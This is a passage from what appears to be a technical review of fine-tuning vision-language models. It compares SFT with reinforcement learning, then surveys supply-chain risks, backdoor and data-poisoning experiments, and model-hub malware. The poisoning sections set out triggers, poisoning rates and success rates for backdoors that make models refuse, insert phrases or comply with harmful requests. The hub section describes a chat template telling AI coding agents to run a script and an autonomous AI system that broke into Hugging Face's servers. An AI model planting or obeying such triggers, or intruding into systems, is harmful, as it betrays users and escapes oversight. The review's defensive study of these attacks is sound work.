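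A newer general model can also make an older specialised one unnecessary. GeoChat is LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned on satellite and aerial images. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested both models in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding*. GeoChat scored 68.7 on one set of questions about such images and LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.7, but on a broader multiple-choice test they were almost equal, at 37.2 and 36.9. Qwen3-VL, with no fine-tuning for the field, scored 70.1 and 64.1 on the same two tests, so on the broader one, replacing the base model helped far more than fine-tuning the old one.

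Specialist models kept an advantage in other tests. Falcon, another remote sensing model, scored 81.2 on the first set of questions. The gap was largest for locating objects from a description. On one dataset, RSThinker's boxes sufficiently overlapped the correct ones in 93.1% of cases, compared with 57.8% for Qwen3-VL and 26.1% for GPT-5. Ma and colleagues took the RSThinker and GPT-5 figures from another paper, so these comparisons are less exact.

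SFT can help very large models too. In *FineVLA* (2026), it raised a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 55.9% to 68.2% on questions about videos of robots, eight points above GPT-5.4's score. The training data and the test came from the same project, so some of the gain may come from learning that project's way of describing movements.

### Missing knowledge and missing format

A prompted model may fail because it can't recognise what is in the picture, or because it gives a kind of answer the test doesn't accept. A clearer prompt may fix the second problem but usually not the first.

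In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) separated the two by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about medical scans, then asking it to draw boxes around organs in 418 tests such as "Locate the liver." The score, IoU, is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover.

| Training data | Result on locating organs |
|---|---|
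| None (original model) | IoU 0.11 |
| Questions and answers | No usable boxes |
| The same, plus examples with shuffled boxes | Usable boxes, IoU 0.02 |
| The same, plus examples with correct boxes | IoU 0.36 to 0.39 |

The shuffled boxes taught the model to write coordinates but gave it no information about where the organs were. The last two versions differed only in whether the boxes matched the images, so the higher score must come from learning to locate organs. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.24 with prompting, although frontier models gave a valid box at least 99% of the time. Always drawing a box in the centre of the image scored 0.10.

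The same fine-tuning had a less clear effect on the model's answers. On open questions from two radiology datasets, the model's score rose from 37.2 to 80.0 on SLAKE, where GPT-5.5 scored 47.6, but fell from 38.1 to 29.0 on VQA-RAD. The paper describes VQA-RAD as outside the training mixture, but the model trained on 1,793 VQA-RAD examples and 5,972 SLAKE examples. If it had mainly learned radiology, both scores should have risen, so much of the SLAKE gain probably came from learning that dataset's usual answers and wording.

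Models can learn an output format from very few examples. *Reading What Images Imply* (2026) asked models to find the opinion an image conveys and mark the part that conveys it. LoRA training on 100 images raised Qwen3.5-9B's similarity to the reference wording from 65.4 to 79.6, while its box accuracy fell slightly, from 47.6% to 45.9%. InternVL3.5-8B's box accuracy rose from 9.8% to 39.0%. A hundred images are unlikely to teach a model that much about locating things, so InternVL3.5-8B had probably been writing its coordinates in the wrong form before training.

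Wang, Xu and Tan (2026) found the same split between wording and location in *RICapBench*, a remote sensing benchmark. They asked models to draw a box around every object in an aerial image and describe each one. They fine-tuned the smaller models with LoRA and prompted the large ones.

| Model | Locating objects | Describing objects | Describing spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max (2.4 trillion parameters), prompted | 21.6 | 18.9 | 5.0 |
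| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted | 17.5 | 14.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, prompted | 6.6 | 16.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 24.6 | 32.3 | 27.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, fine-tuned | 5.5 | 31.1 | 27.6 |
| LocateAnything-3B, fine-tuned | 44.5 | 30.5 | 23.4 |

All the fine-tuned models scored between 28 and 33 on describing objects, however well they found them. Qwen3.8-Max found objects almost as well as the fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B but scored far lower on its descriptions. The description scores cover only objects the model found, and they are higher when the wording resembles the reference captions. Qwen3.8-Flash, a model from the same family as Qwen3.8-Max, wrote those captions following detailed instructions, so Qwen3.8-Max might have done much better with the same instructions. The researchers didn't report scores for the small models before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much SFT improved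 their ability to locate objects.

In other cases, a model has not learned to match what an image shows to the right name. *BananaVLM* (Jena and Arjunan, 2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 80,000 questions and answers about banana plants. The fine-tuned model correctly classified 92.2% of test images into nine classes (eight diseases or other problems, and healthy plants), compared with about 42% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On images from a separate dataset, the fine-tuned model scored 83.3% and Gemini about 20%.

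The vision encoder stayed frozen, so its features must already have contained most of the information needed to tell the diseases apart. Training taught the rest of the model which features go with which disease. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about specialised fields and suggests that the relevant names are too rare in pretraining data. Some of Gemini's errors may still come from the dataset's labels, which treat "Sigatoka" and "Yellow & Black Sigatoka" as separate classes. A model is unlikely to guess that unless the prompt lists them.

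General instruction data is unlikely to supply this kind of knowledge. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers tuned the Qwen2-VL-7B base model on LLaVA's instruction data. It scored 85.5% at recognising fine-grained categories, close to the 87.9% of the official version, which was tuned on two million of the developer's own examples. The choice of base model and pretraining mattered more than the choice of instruction data.

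When a team tests the untuned model, the prompt should therefore include the full list of labels and the rule for ambiguous cases. If the model still confuses two diseases that a specialist can distinguish in the same images, labelled training images are more likely to help.

### Tuning on text alone

Standard recipes for visual assistants put image examples in the SFT data. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) omits them when fine-tuning an open model with about a trillion parameters, and calls this "zero-vision SFT". The aim was to get the model to reason about images and use tools on them, for example by cropping a picture or counting the objects in it.

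The model can learn this from text because it works on images by writing Python code. To estimate an object's size, for example, it can write a program that converts the image to black and white and counts the object's pixels. Good text examples of programming and reasoning are plentiful, while worked examples with images tend to cover only simple diagrams and a few operations. When the developers added human-designed visual examples, the model generalised less well.

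The Kimi K2.5 team thinks text was enough because the model had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. If the model represents a photograph of three buses much as it represents a sentence about three buses, a method it learns from text can also work on the photograph. Their report also suggests that the visual examples did harm because there weren't enough good ones. If that is the reason, better image examples might help, but if joint training is the reason, image examples are unnecessary at this stage. The report calls the comparison preliminary and gives no scores for it.

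Text-only SFT also left a serious weakness in the model, which sometimes ignored the image. The developers corrected this with reinforcement learning on tasks that require the image, such as counting, locating objects and reading charts.

*Mage-VL* (2026), from a team at Microsoft, tested the idea by comparing two versions of a model. Both were first trained on the same captioned-image data from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and finished with the same kind of reinforcement learning. Between these stages, one version received ordinary visual SFT, while the other was trained on the same number of tokens of text-only mathematics and programming examples.

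| Benchmarks | Text-only SFT, then reinforcement learning | Visual SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| General visual questions (9) | 64.4 | 63.7 |
| Reasoning (9) | 41.3 | 33.4 |
| Text and charts (4) | 59.4 | 49.9 |
| Diagrams and counting (2) | 56.9 | 50.5 |
| All 24 | 54.3 | 49.0 |

The text-only version scored higher on 19 of the 24 benchmarks and reached its best result after 2,175 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 4,415 for the other version. Its advantage was 27.3 points on one chart benchmark, but the average advantage would still be 4.4 points without that benchmark. It scored lower on the other five benchmarks, with the largest gap, 7.1 points, on RealWorldQA, which asks about photographs of real scenes.

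The controls are good, but they do not establish the cause. The two SFT sets differed both in subject and in whether they included images, and mathematics and programming examples should help most on reasoning tests. A version trained on mathematics problems with images would show whether leaving out the images mattered. The team also mixed the text examples into the captioned-image stage, so the model was still training on images. No version combined text and visual SFT, and the released Mage-VL model used neither text-only SFT nor reinforcement learning.

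Text-only SFT can also damage a model that its developer has already tuned. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on long written solutions to mathematics problems improved its performance on visual mathematics problems but significantly lowered its score on MMMU, the broad test of expert knowledge. In the Mage-VL comparison, the text-only version scored 7.2 points higher on MMMU than the visual SFT version, but it had reinforcement learning afterwards and was not compared with an already tuned assistant.

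The case for text-only tuning is weak for captioning and short answers. It relies on visual knowledge the model already has, and training on programming text cannot teach the model what a diseased banana leaf looks like.

### SFT and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on several of its own answers to each prompt, favouring those that earn a high reward. Chu and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known comparison with SFT, using an arithmetic card game and a navigation task with real-world images. According to the summary in *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), models trained with SFT tended to memorise the training data and did poorly on unfamiliar versions of the tasks, while those trained with reinforcement learning generalised better. The same paper cites a study of medical multiple-choice questions in which reinforcement learning beat SFT by eight points on unfamiliar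 data.

Researchers disagree about the reason for such gaps. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that many comparisons mix the effect of the method with differences in training settings, data quality and the starting model's ability. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for an explanation in the data and tests how SFT performs on examples of different difficulty.

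Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, drew the data for both methods from the same source. They trained four Qwen models on visual reasoning problems, using about 50,000 worked solutions for SFT and about 30,000 problems for reinforcement learning. GRPO and DAPO are two common forms of reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over four tests of visual mathematics:

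| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 55.2 |

SFT did better than GRPO on the three weaker models, and both forms of reinforcement learning did better on the strongest one. The way GRPO scores answers helps explain this. It compares each answer's reward, rᵢ, with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt:

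Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage A is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4, so training strongly favours the correct one. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. A weak model often produces only wrong answers, whereas SFT always gives it a correct solution to learn from.

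SFT also needed less data, performing about as well with 2,000 examples as GRPO did with 20,000, but it stopped improving at larger dataset sizes while GRPO continued to improve. GRPO's reward kept rising after accuracy on the test problems had begun to fall, so a team can't use the reward alone to decide when to stop training.

In this comparison, larger Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, wrote the SFT solutions, so the smaller models learned from stronger ones under SFT but only from their own attempts under reinforcement learning. The result is useful to the many teams that have access to a stronger model, but it doesn't show that SFT is better when both methods learn from the same information. The researchers also used different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs for the two methods, and didn't match the compute.

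Models that improved on reasoning tests didn't reliably improve on ordinary visual questions. Yu and colleagues ran five visual tests that don't focus on reasoning. The average for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 69.3 before training, 67.4 after SFT, 67.1 after GRPO and 65.8 after DAPO. SFT on reasoning also lowered the RealWorldQA scores of all three models in this comparison by 4 to 7 points. Mathematics results are therefore a poor basis for choosing a training method when a team needs short answers about photographs.

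### Radiology reports as a captioning test

None of these comparisons involved training a model specifically for COCO captions or VQAv2. The closest to captioning is the chest X-ray work by Gundersen and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write the findings section of a report from one image. They tried SFT and reinforcement learning separately and together.

| Training | RadCliQ (lower is better) | GREEN | CheXbert, average over findings |
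|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 21.9 | 20.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.05 | 25.8 | 22.3 |
| SFT only | 1.14 | 29.1 | 30.5 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.86 | 32.7 | 33.4 |

RadCliQ combines several measures of how closely a report matches the radiologist's. It was also the reward, so reinforcement learning should improve it. GREEN and CheXbert assess clinical content in other ways, and GREEN was not part of the reward. Reinforcement learning alone did better than SFT on RadCliQ but worse on GREEN and CheXbert. Combining the two methods gave the best results on all three metrics.

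A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already generates at least occasionally. If the model never mentions a rare abnormality, no sampled report can be rewarded for mentioning it, whereas an SFT example supplies the right term. This would also explain why the gap was widest on the CheXbert average, which gives rare findings as much weight as common ones.

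SFT and reinforcement learning didn't use matched amounts of data or compute. SFT made two passes through more than a million examples, which covered several tasks besides report writing. Reinforcement learning used about 154,000 prompts and generated eight reports for each, or about 1.2 million reports. The combined version also had more training than either method alone, which may explain some of its advantage.

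Results also depended heavily on the reward. When the team rewarded only RadGraph-F1, which compares the medical terms and relations in two reports, the model wrote very short reports and did not improve on any other measure. Using CIDEr as the reward for captioning carries a similar risk, because it gives higher scores to typical wording without checking whether the objects in the caption are in the image.

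## Where outside data and weights enter in practice

Teams rarely produce everything that goes into SFT themselves. They usually download a released model, often train it on public examples or on answers that another model wrote, and may pay a cloud company to run the training. At each step, someone outside the team can influence what the model learns.

An attacker can insert harmful examples into the training data, which researchers call data poisoning. The poisoning rate is the share of examples the attacker controls. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger.

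### Public models, public examples and model-written answers

The tutorial *Supervised Fine-Tuning (SFT) for VLMs on Medical Image Data* shows a common workflow. The user downloads MedGemma or Qwen2.5-VL and trains it to measure tumours or locate organs, using a public dataset with 30.8 million annotated samples. One setting uploads each saved copy of the LoRA adapter (a learned correction to the original weights) to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Another merges the adapter into the original weights and uploads the full model. Other teams can then start from either upload without checking the training examples.

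Teams that tune closed models use public data too. OpenAI's *Vision Fine-tuning on GPT-4o for Visual Question Answering* takes its examples from OCR-VQA, a dataset on Hugging Face with 207,572 images of books and about a million questions about their titles, authors and genres.

In other projects, a larger model writes the answers. AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite Fine-Tuning* describes teaching a small model to draw a few large boxes around groups of objects in aerial photographs, instead of dozens of small ones. According to besthub.dev's *Achieving Pro‑Level Vision Detection with Minimal Cost*, the training set had about 10 to 50 images, and the larger Nova Pro model wrote the labels. Google Cloud offers this kind of training as a service, described in *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. Whoever controls the larger model has as much influence over the answers as a human annotator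 would.

Some teams fine-tune only on their own data. The ride and delivery company Grab collects street images from its drivers and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 100 examples to improve its maps. OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024) reports that this improved lane counting by 20% and speed-limit sign localization by 13%.

### Hosted services and their checks

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting any new training jobs on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

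Several other companies still offer image fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce general availability of SFT for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026, and its *Image tuning* explains how to tune Gemini models on images. AWS's *Preparing data for SFT on Amazon Nova 2* covers Amazon's own small model, and its *Prepare data for fine-tuning your models* also lists Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models. In May 2026, Microsoft listed two OpenAI models that customers could tune with images on Azure. Fireworks AI's *Supervised Fine Tuning* and Alibaba Cloud's *Supervised Fine-Tuning* describe services for open Qwen models.

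| Service | Models | Number of examples | Checks described in the tuning guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (closing) | GPT-4o | Up to 50,000 with images | Images before training, harmful output after |
| Microsoft Azure | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | – | Images and text before training, harmful output after |
| Google Cloud | Gemini | – | None |
| AWS | Nova 2 Lite | 8 to 20,000 | Data format |
| Fireworks AI | Qwen2.5-VL | 3 to 3 million | None |
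| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3-VL | 100 to 100,000 recommended | None |

The companies may also apply checks that their guides don't mention. Of these guides, OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* gives the most detail about checks. Before training, OpenAI removes images that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs. After training, it tests the model in 13 categories of harmful output, such as hate, violence and instructions for self-harm, and blocks the model if too many responses in any category fail.

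As of March 2025, Microsoft rejected training data with harmful content above a set severity and tested the tuned model for harmful responses. As of July 2025, it also skipped images with people, faces or CAPTCHAs.

These checks could stop a customer who openly trains a model to write abuse, but they aren't designed to find wrong answers about harmless pictures. Suppose a factory tunes a model to inspect its products, and the model learns from a poisoned dataset to answer "no defects" whenever a small blue sticker is visible. The images and answers break no content rule, and a safety test is very unlikely to include the sticker. OpenAI doesn't mention any check for hidden triggers.

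The services also differ in how they receive images, which affects who could alter them. OpenAI and Google Cloud accept public URLs in place of image files. Whoever controls the URL can replace the image after a team reviews it but before the training job fetches it. If the domain has expired, a stranger may be able to register it and supply a different image.

AWS requires the images to be in the same storage area as the dataset, and Fireworks AI requires them inside the training file, so an outsider would have to break into the customer's storage to change them. On other services, a team can get the same protection by downloading the web images once, reviewing the copies and training on those. Public datasets that consist of web addresses also expose teams to altered images, unless their creators publish a checksum (a short code calculated from the file) for each image.

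### How far a few examples go

The most obvious reason to target SFT is that its datasets can be very small. AWS recommends at least 200 examples for each task. *BackdoorVLM* tested poisoning rates of up to 5%, which would be 10 examples in a dataset of that size. In LLaVA-1.5's mixture of 665,000 examples, 5% would be 33,250.

The way developers mix datasets can also increase an attacker's share of the training data. Under Molmo2's square-root sampling, a dataset of 10,000 examples mixed with one of a million supplies 9.1% of the training examples, compared with about 1% under proportional sampling. Each example in the smaller dataset, including any that an attacker added, therefore appears about nine times as often.

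But small datasets are easier to check. At 30 seconds per example, one person could review 200 examples in less than two hours, while LLaVA-1.5's mixture would take more than 5,500 hours. The smallest datasets are also often private, like Grab's. The greatest risk may therefore come from small public datasets that many teams reuse without checking them.

### Checking images and text together

A poisoned example may look harmless until someone compares the image with the text. For example, a photograph of a bus may be paired with the caption "A large truck sitting next to a very tall building." Each is ordinary on its own, so a filter that checks images and captions separately would accept both.

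Comparing data by hand is hard at scale, but models can do some of it, as they did for FineVision. Teams that combine existing collections, as LoopVL's developers did, also inherit any problems in them.

A mismatch doesn't prove that someone tampered with the data. About 5% of the examples Shiono and colleagues checked had accidental mismatches, as high as the largest poisoning rate in *BackdoorVLM*, so an attacker's examples could easily be mistaken for ordinary errors.

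*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) shows that a backdoor's trigger can also be an ordinary concept in a natural image. Early backdoor research often used visible marks, such as a coloured square in the corner, which a reviewer might notice. If the trigger is a dog, for example, the reviewer can only notice that the answers to pictures of dogs are wrong.

### Whether later training removes the behaviour

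For an outside team, SFT is often the last training the model receives, so nothing afterwards can overwrite a backdoor added by an attacker. Large developers usually apply reinforcement learning after SFT, but this may not remove the backdoor either. Further training adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance on the new training examples. If none of those examples contains the backdoor's trigger, the backdoor will disappear only as a side effect.

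The forgetting experiments suggest that such side effects vary. Colasurdo and colleagues' model lost a newly learned skill during later training, but safe examples only partly repaired Gulati and Raval's harmful model. Neither experiment involved a hidden trigger, so they are only indirect evidence.

An attacker who publishes a backdoored model needs the backdoor to survive other teams' later SFT, whereas one who poisons a team's final dataset doesn't have this problem.

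### Adapters and finished models

LoRA makes altered models easier to produce and share. A seven-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A rank-16 adapter takes up only about 110 megabytes if it has about 0.8% as many parameters, as in the earlier single-matrix example, and it may need only a few thousand training examples. This helps honest developers just as much, though, and an attacker still has to persuade people to download the adapter.

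Sharing weights also gives an attacker more freedom than adding malicious examples to someone else's dataset. The attacker controls the whole training process, and people who download the model can't inspect the examples it was trained on. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two attacks of this kind on captioning and visual question answering. One of them, TrojVLM, makes the model insert text chosen by the attacker into its output.

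The other attack, VLOOD, works without the model's original training data, which many developers don't publish. It trains on other data and adds loss terms that preserve the model's normal behaviour and keep the altered output relevant to the image. An attacker who can only add examples to a public dataset couldn't use those terms, because the victim chooses the loss.

### Why test scores can miss a backdoor

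Accuracy and CIDEr are averages over test images, few or none of which will contain the trigger. If a trigger occurs naturally in one of every 10,000 photographs, a test set of 5,000 images has a 61% chance of not containing it. Even if one image contains the trigger and the model gets it wrong, accuracy falls by only 0.02 percentage points.

A poisoned model can appear to work well. In *BackdoorVLM*'s experiments, the caption score of a poisoned Qwen2.5-VL more than tripled. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* also reports that the quality of TrojVLM's output stayed high.

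Common triggers are harder to hide. If the trigger were any picture of a dog, thousands of users might get wrong answers, and ordinary tests would include many affected images. A rare trigger is safer for the attacker, but the attacker usually has to arrange for it to appear.

### What an attacker needs

Poisoning an SFT dataset helps an attacker only if a particular team trains on it, deploys the model and later runs it on an input containing the trigger. The attacker must also gain something from the changed answer, which is easier to imagine for a model that approves insurance photographs than for one that captions holiday pictures.

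The main obstacle for attackers is access, because they usually need to influence both the image and the answer. For example, one of Grab's drivers could put a sticker in a street scene, but the person labelling the picture would still have to write the wrong answer. A team that collects its own images and labels them in-house therefore closes off most routes for outsiders, although a dishonest employee could still add harmful examples.

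Teams that use outside files can reduce the risk by recording where each file came from, using a fixed version and comparing its checksum with the publisher's. A matching checksum shows that the file hasn't changed since the publisher computed theirs, but not that the publisher was honest or checked the data properly.

### Attacks on model hubs

The documented attacks on Hugging Face in 2026 mostly used malicious code and didn't depend on what a model had learned. In May, the security company HiddenLayer found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model under a similar name. Users who followed its instructions ran a script that downloaded a password-stealing program.

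HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the accounts that liked the copy had names that followed two automatic patterns. Download counts are therefore a poor way to decide which model to trust.

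A dataset can also carry harmful code. In July, an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face's servers, starting with a malicious dataset that ran code when the site processed it. The system then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) attributed the break-in to OpenAI's models.

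Someone with enough access to a model hub could replace files that many teams already trust. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an incident in which a dataset ran code through two routes, which the company has since closed. The company says it found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

In another attack, on November 24, a new account uploaded a supposedly fine-tuned Llama model. The files contained a program for stealing credentials and no weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The program ran if a user loaded the model with a setting that allows outside code. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories used in the attack the same day. The security company JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back data from a real victim.

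Three days later, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models with a combined 2,428 downloads. That is about one in 655,000 repositories, counting only the kinds of tampering the scan could detect.

The five models came as GGUF files, a common format for running language models on personal computers. Each file includes a chat template, a short script that arranges the user's message before the model receives it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), two of the files had a Windows program hidden after the weights that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. The attacker later changed the template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and run the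 program. A team that had checked only an early version would have missed this change, which is another reason to pin downloads to a specific version.

In the other three models, the template contained an instruction for AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". This works much like a backdoor, since a particular phrase triggers harmful behaviour. But anyone can read and replace the template, whereas a learned backdoor is spread across the weights and isn't written out as text.

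### Whether anyone has found a backdoored VLM in use

None of these incidents involved a VLM that had learned a backdoor, and there seems to be no publicly confirmed case outside research. Confirming one would be difficult because an investigator would have to find the trigger, show that it reliably changes the model's answers, and rule out an innocent cause. For example, the model that gave every Indian-style check the same date had learned to do so from ordinary training data.

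The lack of reports of backdoored VLMs in use is weak evidence that there are none. Malware leaves traces that security software can recognise, such as a hidden program or a connection to an unknown server. A backdoored VLM gives a wrong answer, which a user may take for a normal mistake. If ten backdoored VLMs were in use, and each had an independent 5% chance that someone would discover and report it, there would still be about a 60% chance of no reports.

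Learned backdoors may also be rare because attackers have easier options. A program that steals passwords can be useful to an attacker as soon as someone runs it on almost any computer, while a backdoor in a captioning model is useful only if the victim uses the model for something valuable and the trigger appears at the right time. This would make learned backdoors more attractive for targeted sabotage or fraud than for ordinary theft.

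## Poisoning experiments and what they found

Researchers have put backdoors into many VLMs. Their experiments show that a backdoor can require only a few poisoned examples and that the model can behave normally when the trigger is absent.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's chosen behaviour appears. It needs to be compared with the rate when the trigger is absent. *Under the Skin* (2026) backdoored the language-model part of several VLMs. In one of its tests, the attacker wanted the model to label reviews as negative, and the success rate without the trigger was about 50% because half of the reviews were negative.

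### What the attacker controls

*BackdoorVLM* distinguishes data-level attackers, who can only add poisoned examples, from training-level attackers, who also control the training process. A data-level attacker might upload captioned photographs to a public dataset, but the team that trains on them chooses the loss, the learning rate and the number of epochs. *ProjLens* (2026) argues that this limited access is enough to create a backdoor, because the team's own SFT installs it.

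A training-level attacker fine-tunes the model and then publishes it, or runs a tuning service for other people. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that such an attacker can change only the connector or the LoRA weights, because a user could detect changes to the other parts by comparing them with the official release.

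The loss shows the difference between the two attackers. It splits into a sum over the clean examples and a sum over the poisoned ones:

total loss = Σ loss(clean example) + λ · Σ loss(poisoned example)

For a data-level attacker, λ is 1 because the training software treats all examples alike. A training-level attacker can raise λ or add other terms. *BackdoorVLM* writes the formula with averages instead of sums but still sets λ to 1 for data-level attacks. Taken literally, this would give 200 poisoned examples the same total weight as 20,000 clean ones. In ordinary SFT, the poisoned examples would have about 1% of the total weight if all examples count equally.

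A model can keep its loss low on both clean and poisoned examples because the trigger makes their inputs different. If a photograph of a bus appears once with the answer "yellow" and once with a small patch and a refusal, a model that detects the patch can fit both examples. Ordinary test images contain no patch, so the model's score on them can stay almost the same.

Suppose 200 of 20,200 examples have the patch and a refusal. A model that can't detect the patch minimises its loss by giving the refusal a probability of about 1% on every image. Plain decoding then never produces a refusal, and the attack success rate is zero. If p is the poisoned share, learning to detect the patch can reduce the average loss per example by at most:

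−p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

With 200 poisoned examples this is 0.056, and with 1,000 it is 0.19. The incentive to learn the trigger therefore starts small and grows quickly with the number of poisoned examples. The formula doesn't show whether the model will learn the trigger, or whether learning it will disturb other abilities that depend on the same weights.

### Five behaviours at a poisoning rate of 1%

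The broadest test is in *BackdoorVLM*, which added about 200 poisoned examples to its 20,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the encoder frozen. For LLaVA-1.5, two epochs with a batch size of 128 gave only about 316 updates. The attacks had five goals:

- refusing a harmless request
- adding the attacker's phrase to the end of a normal answer
- complying with a harmful request
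- replacing one concept with another, so that a car becomes a banana
- describing the *Mona Lisa* instead of the actual picture

Of the 12 attacks the researchers tried, three used text triggers, five used image triggers and four combined the two. The table gives success rates, in percent, for one text trigger and three image triggers. Two of the goals don't apply when the trigger replaces the whole image.

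| Model and trigger | Refusal | Added phrase | Harmful request | Wrong concept | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, unusual word | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 73.0 | 98.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, small patch | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 17.1 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, faint overlay on the whole image | 97.3 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 70.2 | 93.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, whole image replaced | 99.9 | – | 99.7 | – | 98.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, unusual word | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.5 | 99.0 |
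| Qwen2.5-VL, small patch | 5.2 | 0.0 | 37.2 | 19.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, faint overlay on the whole image | 64.3 | 29.9 | 69.0 | 36.3 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, whole image replaced | 94.9 | – | 100.0 | – | 79.1 |

Every text trigger worked at least 97% of the time on both models, except when the attack replaced a concept. A given word always enters the language model as the same token vectors, which probably makes a text trigger easy to learn. The small patch appeared in a different place in each image, and the frozen encoder mixed the patch's features with those of its surroundings.

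Changes to the whole image often worked, but size alone doesn't explain this, because a faint wave pattern across the whole image did about as badly as the patch. The model complied with 32.3% of harmful requests when the patch was present, but that figure overstates the patch's effect, since the same model complied with 26.1% without it.

The harmful-request test shows how a poisoned model can appear safer than the original. LLaVA-1.5 complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. After poisoning with a text trigger, it complied with none of them without the trigger and over 99% with it. The poisoned data included refusals of similar requests without the trigger, so the model learned both behaviours. A team that ran only an ordinary safety test would think fine-tuning had fixed the problem. However, any answer with the expected opening words counted as compliance, so some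 answers may have been useless to an attacker.

Replacing a concept was the hardest goal for most attacks. The model has to change one word and keep the rest of the answer relevant to the picture, whereas a refusal is the same sentence every time. The two concepts, cars and bananas, also have little in common. An attack called Shadowcast, which makes images of one concept resemble another to the model, never succeeded on this pair, but it was designed for more similar concepts.

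Shadowcast also differs from a backdoor in needing no trigger. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a few poisoned examples of this kind can make a model misidentify ordinary images or describe them in a misleading, persuasive way. These errors, like a backdoor with a common trigger, would be easier to detect in ordinary tests.

### When the trigger has two parts

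Some attacks put part of the trigger in the prompt and part in the image, so that the behaviour should appear only when both are present. The models mostly learned to respond to the text part. With the simplest combined trigger, LLaVA-1.5 refused 100% of requests with only the text part and none with only the image part.

This is partly because, once the text trigger reliably predicts the refusal, the loss on the poisoned examples is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing more about the patch. *BackdoorVLM* then added examples that had only one part of the trigger and a normal answer. With one of the more elaborate triggers, this reduced the success rate of the text part alone from 100% to 9.3%, while both parts together still worked 98.8% of the time. With the simplest trigger, the text part alone still worked 79.1% of the time, almost as often as both together.

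### Five percent, and the choice of weights

The small patch became much more effective when the researchers raised the poisoning rate to about 5%, or 1,000 examples. They also varied which parts of LLaVA-1.5 they trained. The last column gives ordinary VQA accuracy for the models with the refusal backdoor, and the other columns give success rates in percent.

| Parts trained | Refusal | Added phrase | Harmful request | Wrong concept | Wrong picture | VQA accuracy |
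|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8 | 86.8 | 97.1 | 41.4 | 85.6 | 75.8 |
| Language model | 99.6 | 91.6 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 45.7 | 75.1 |
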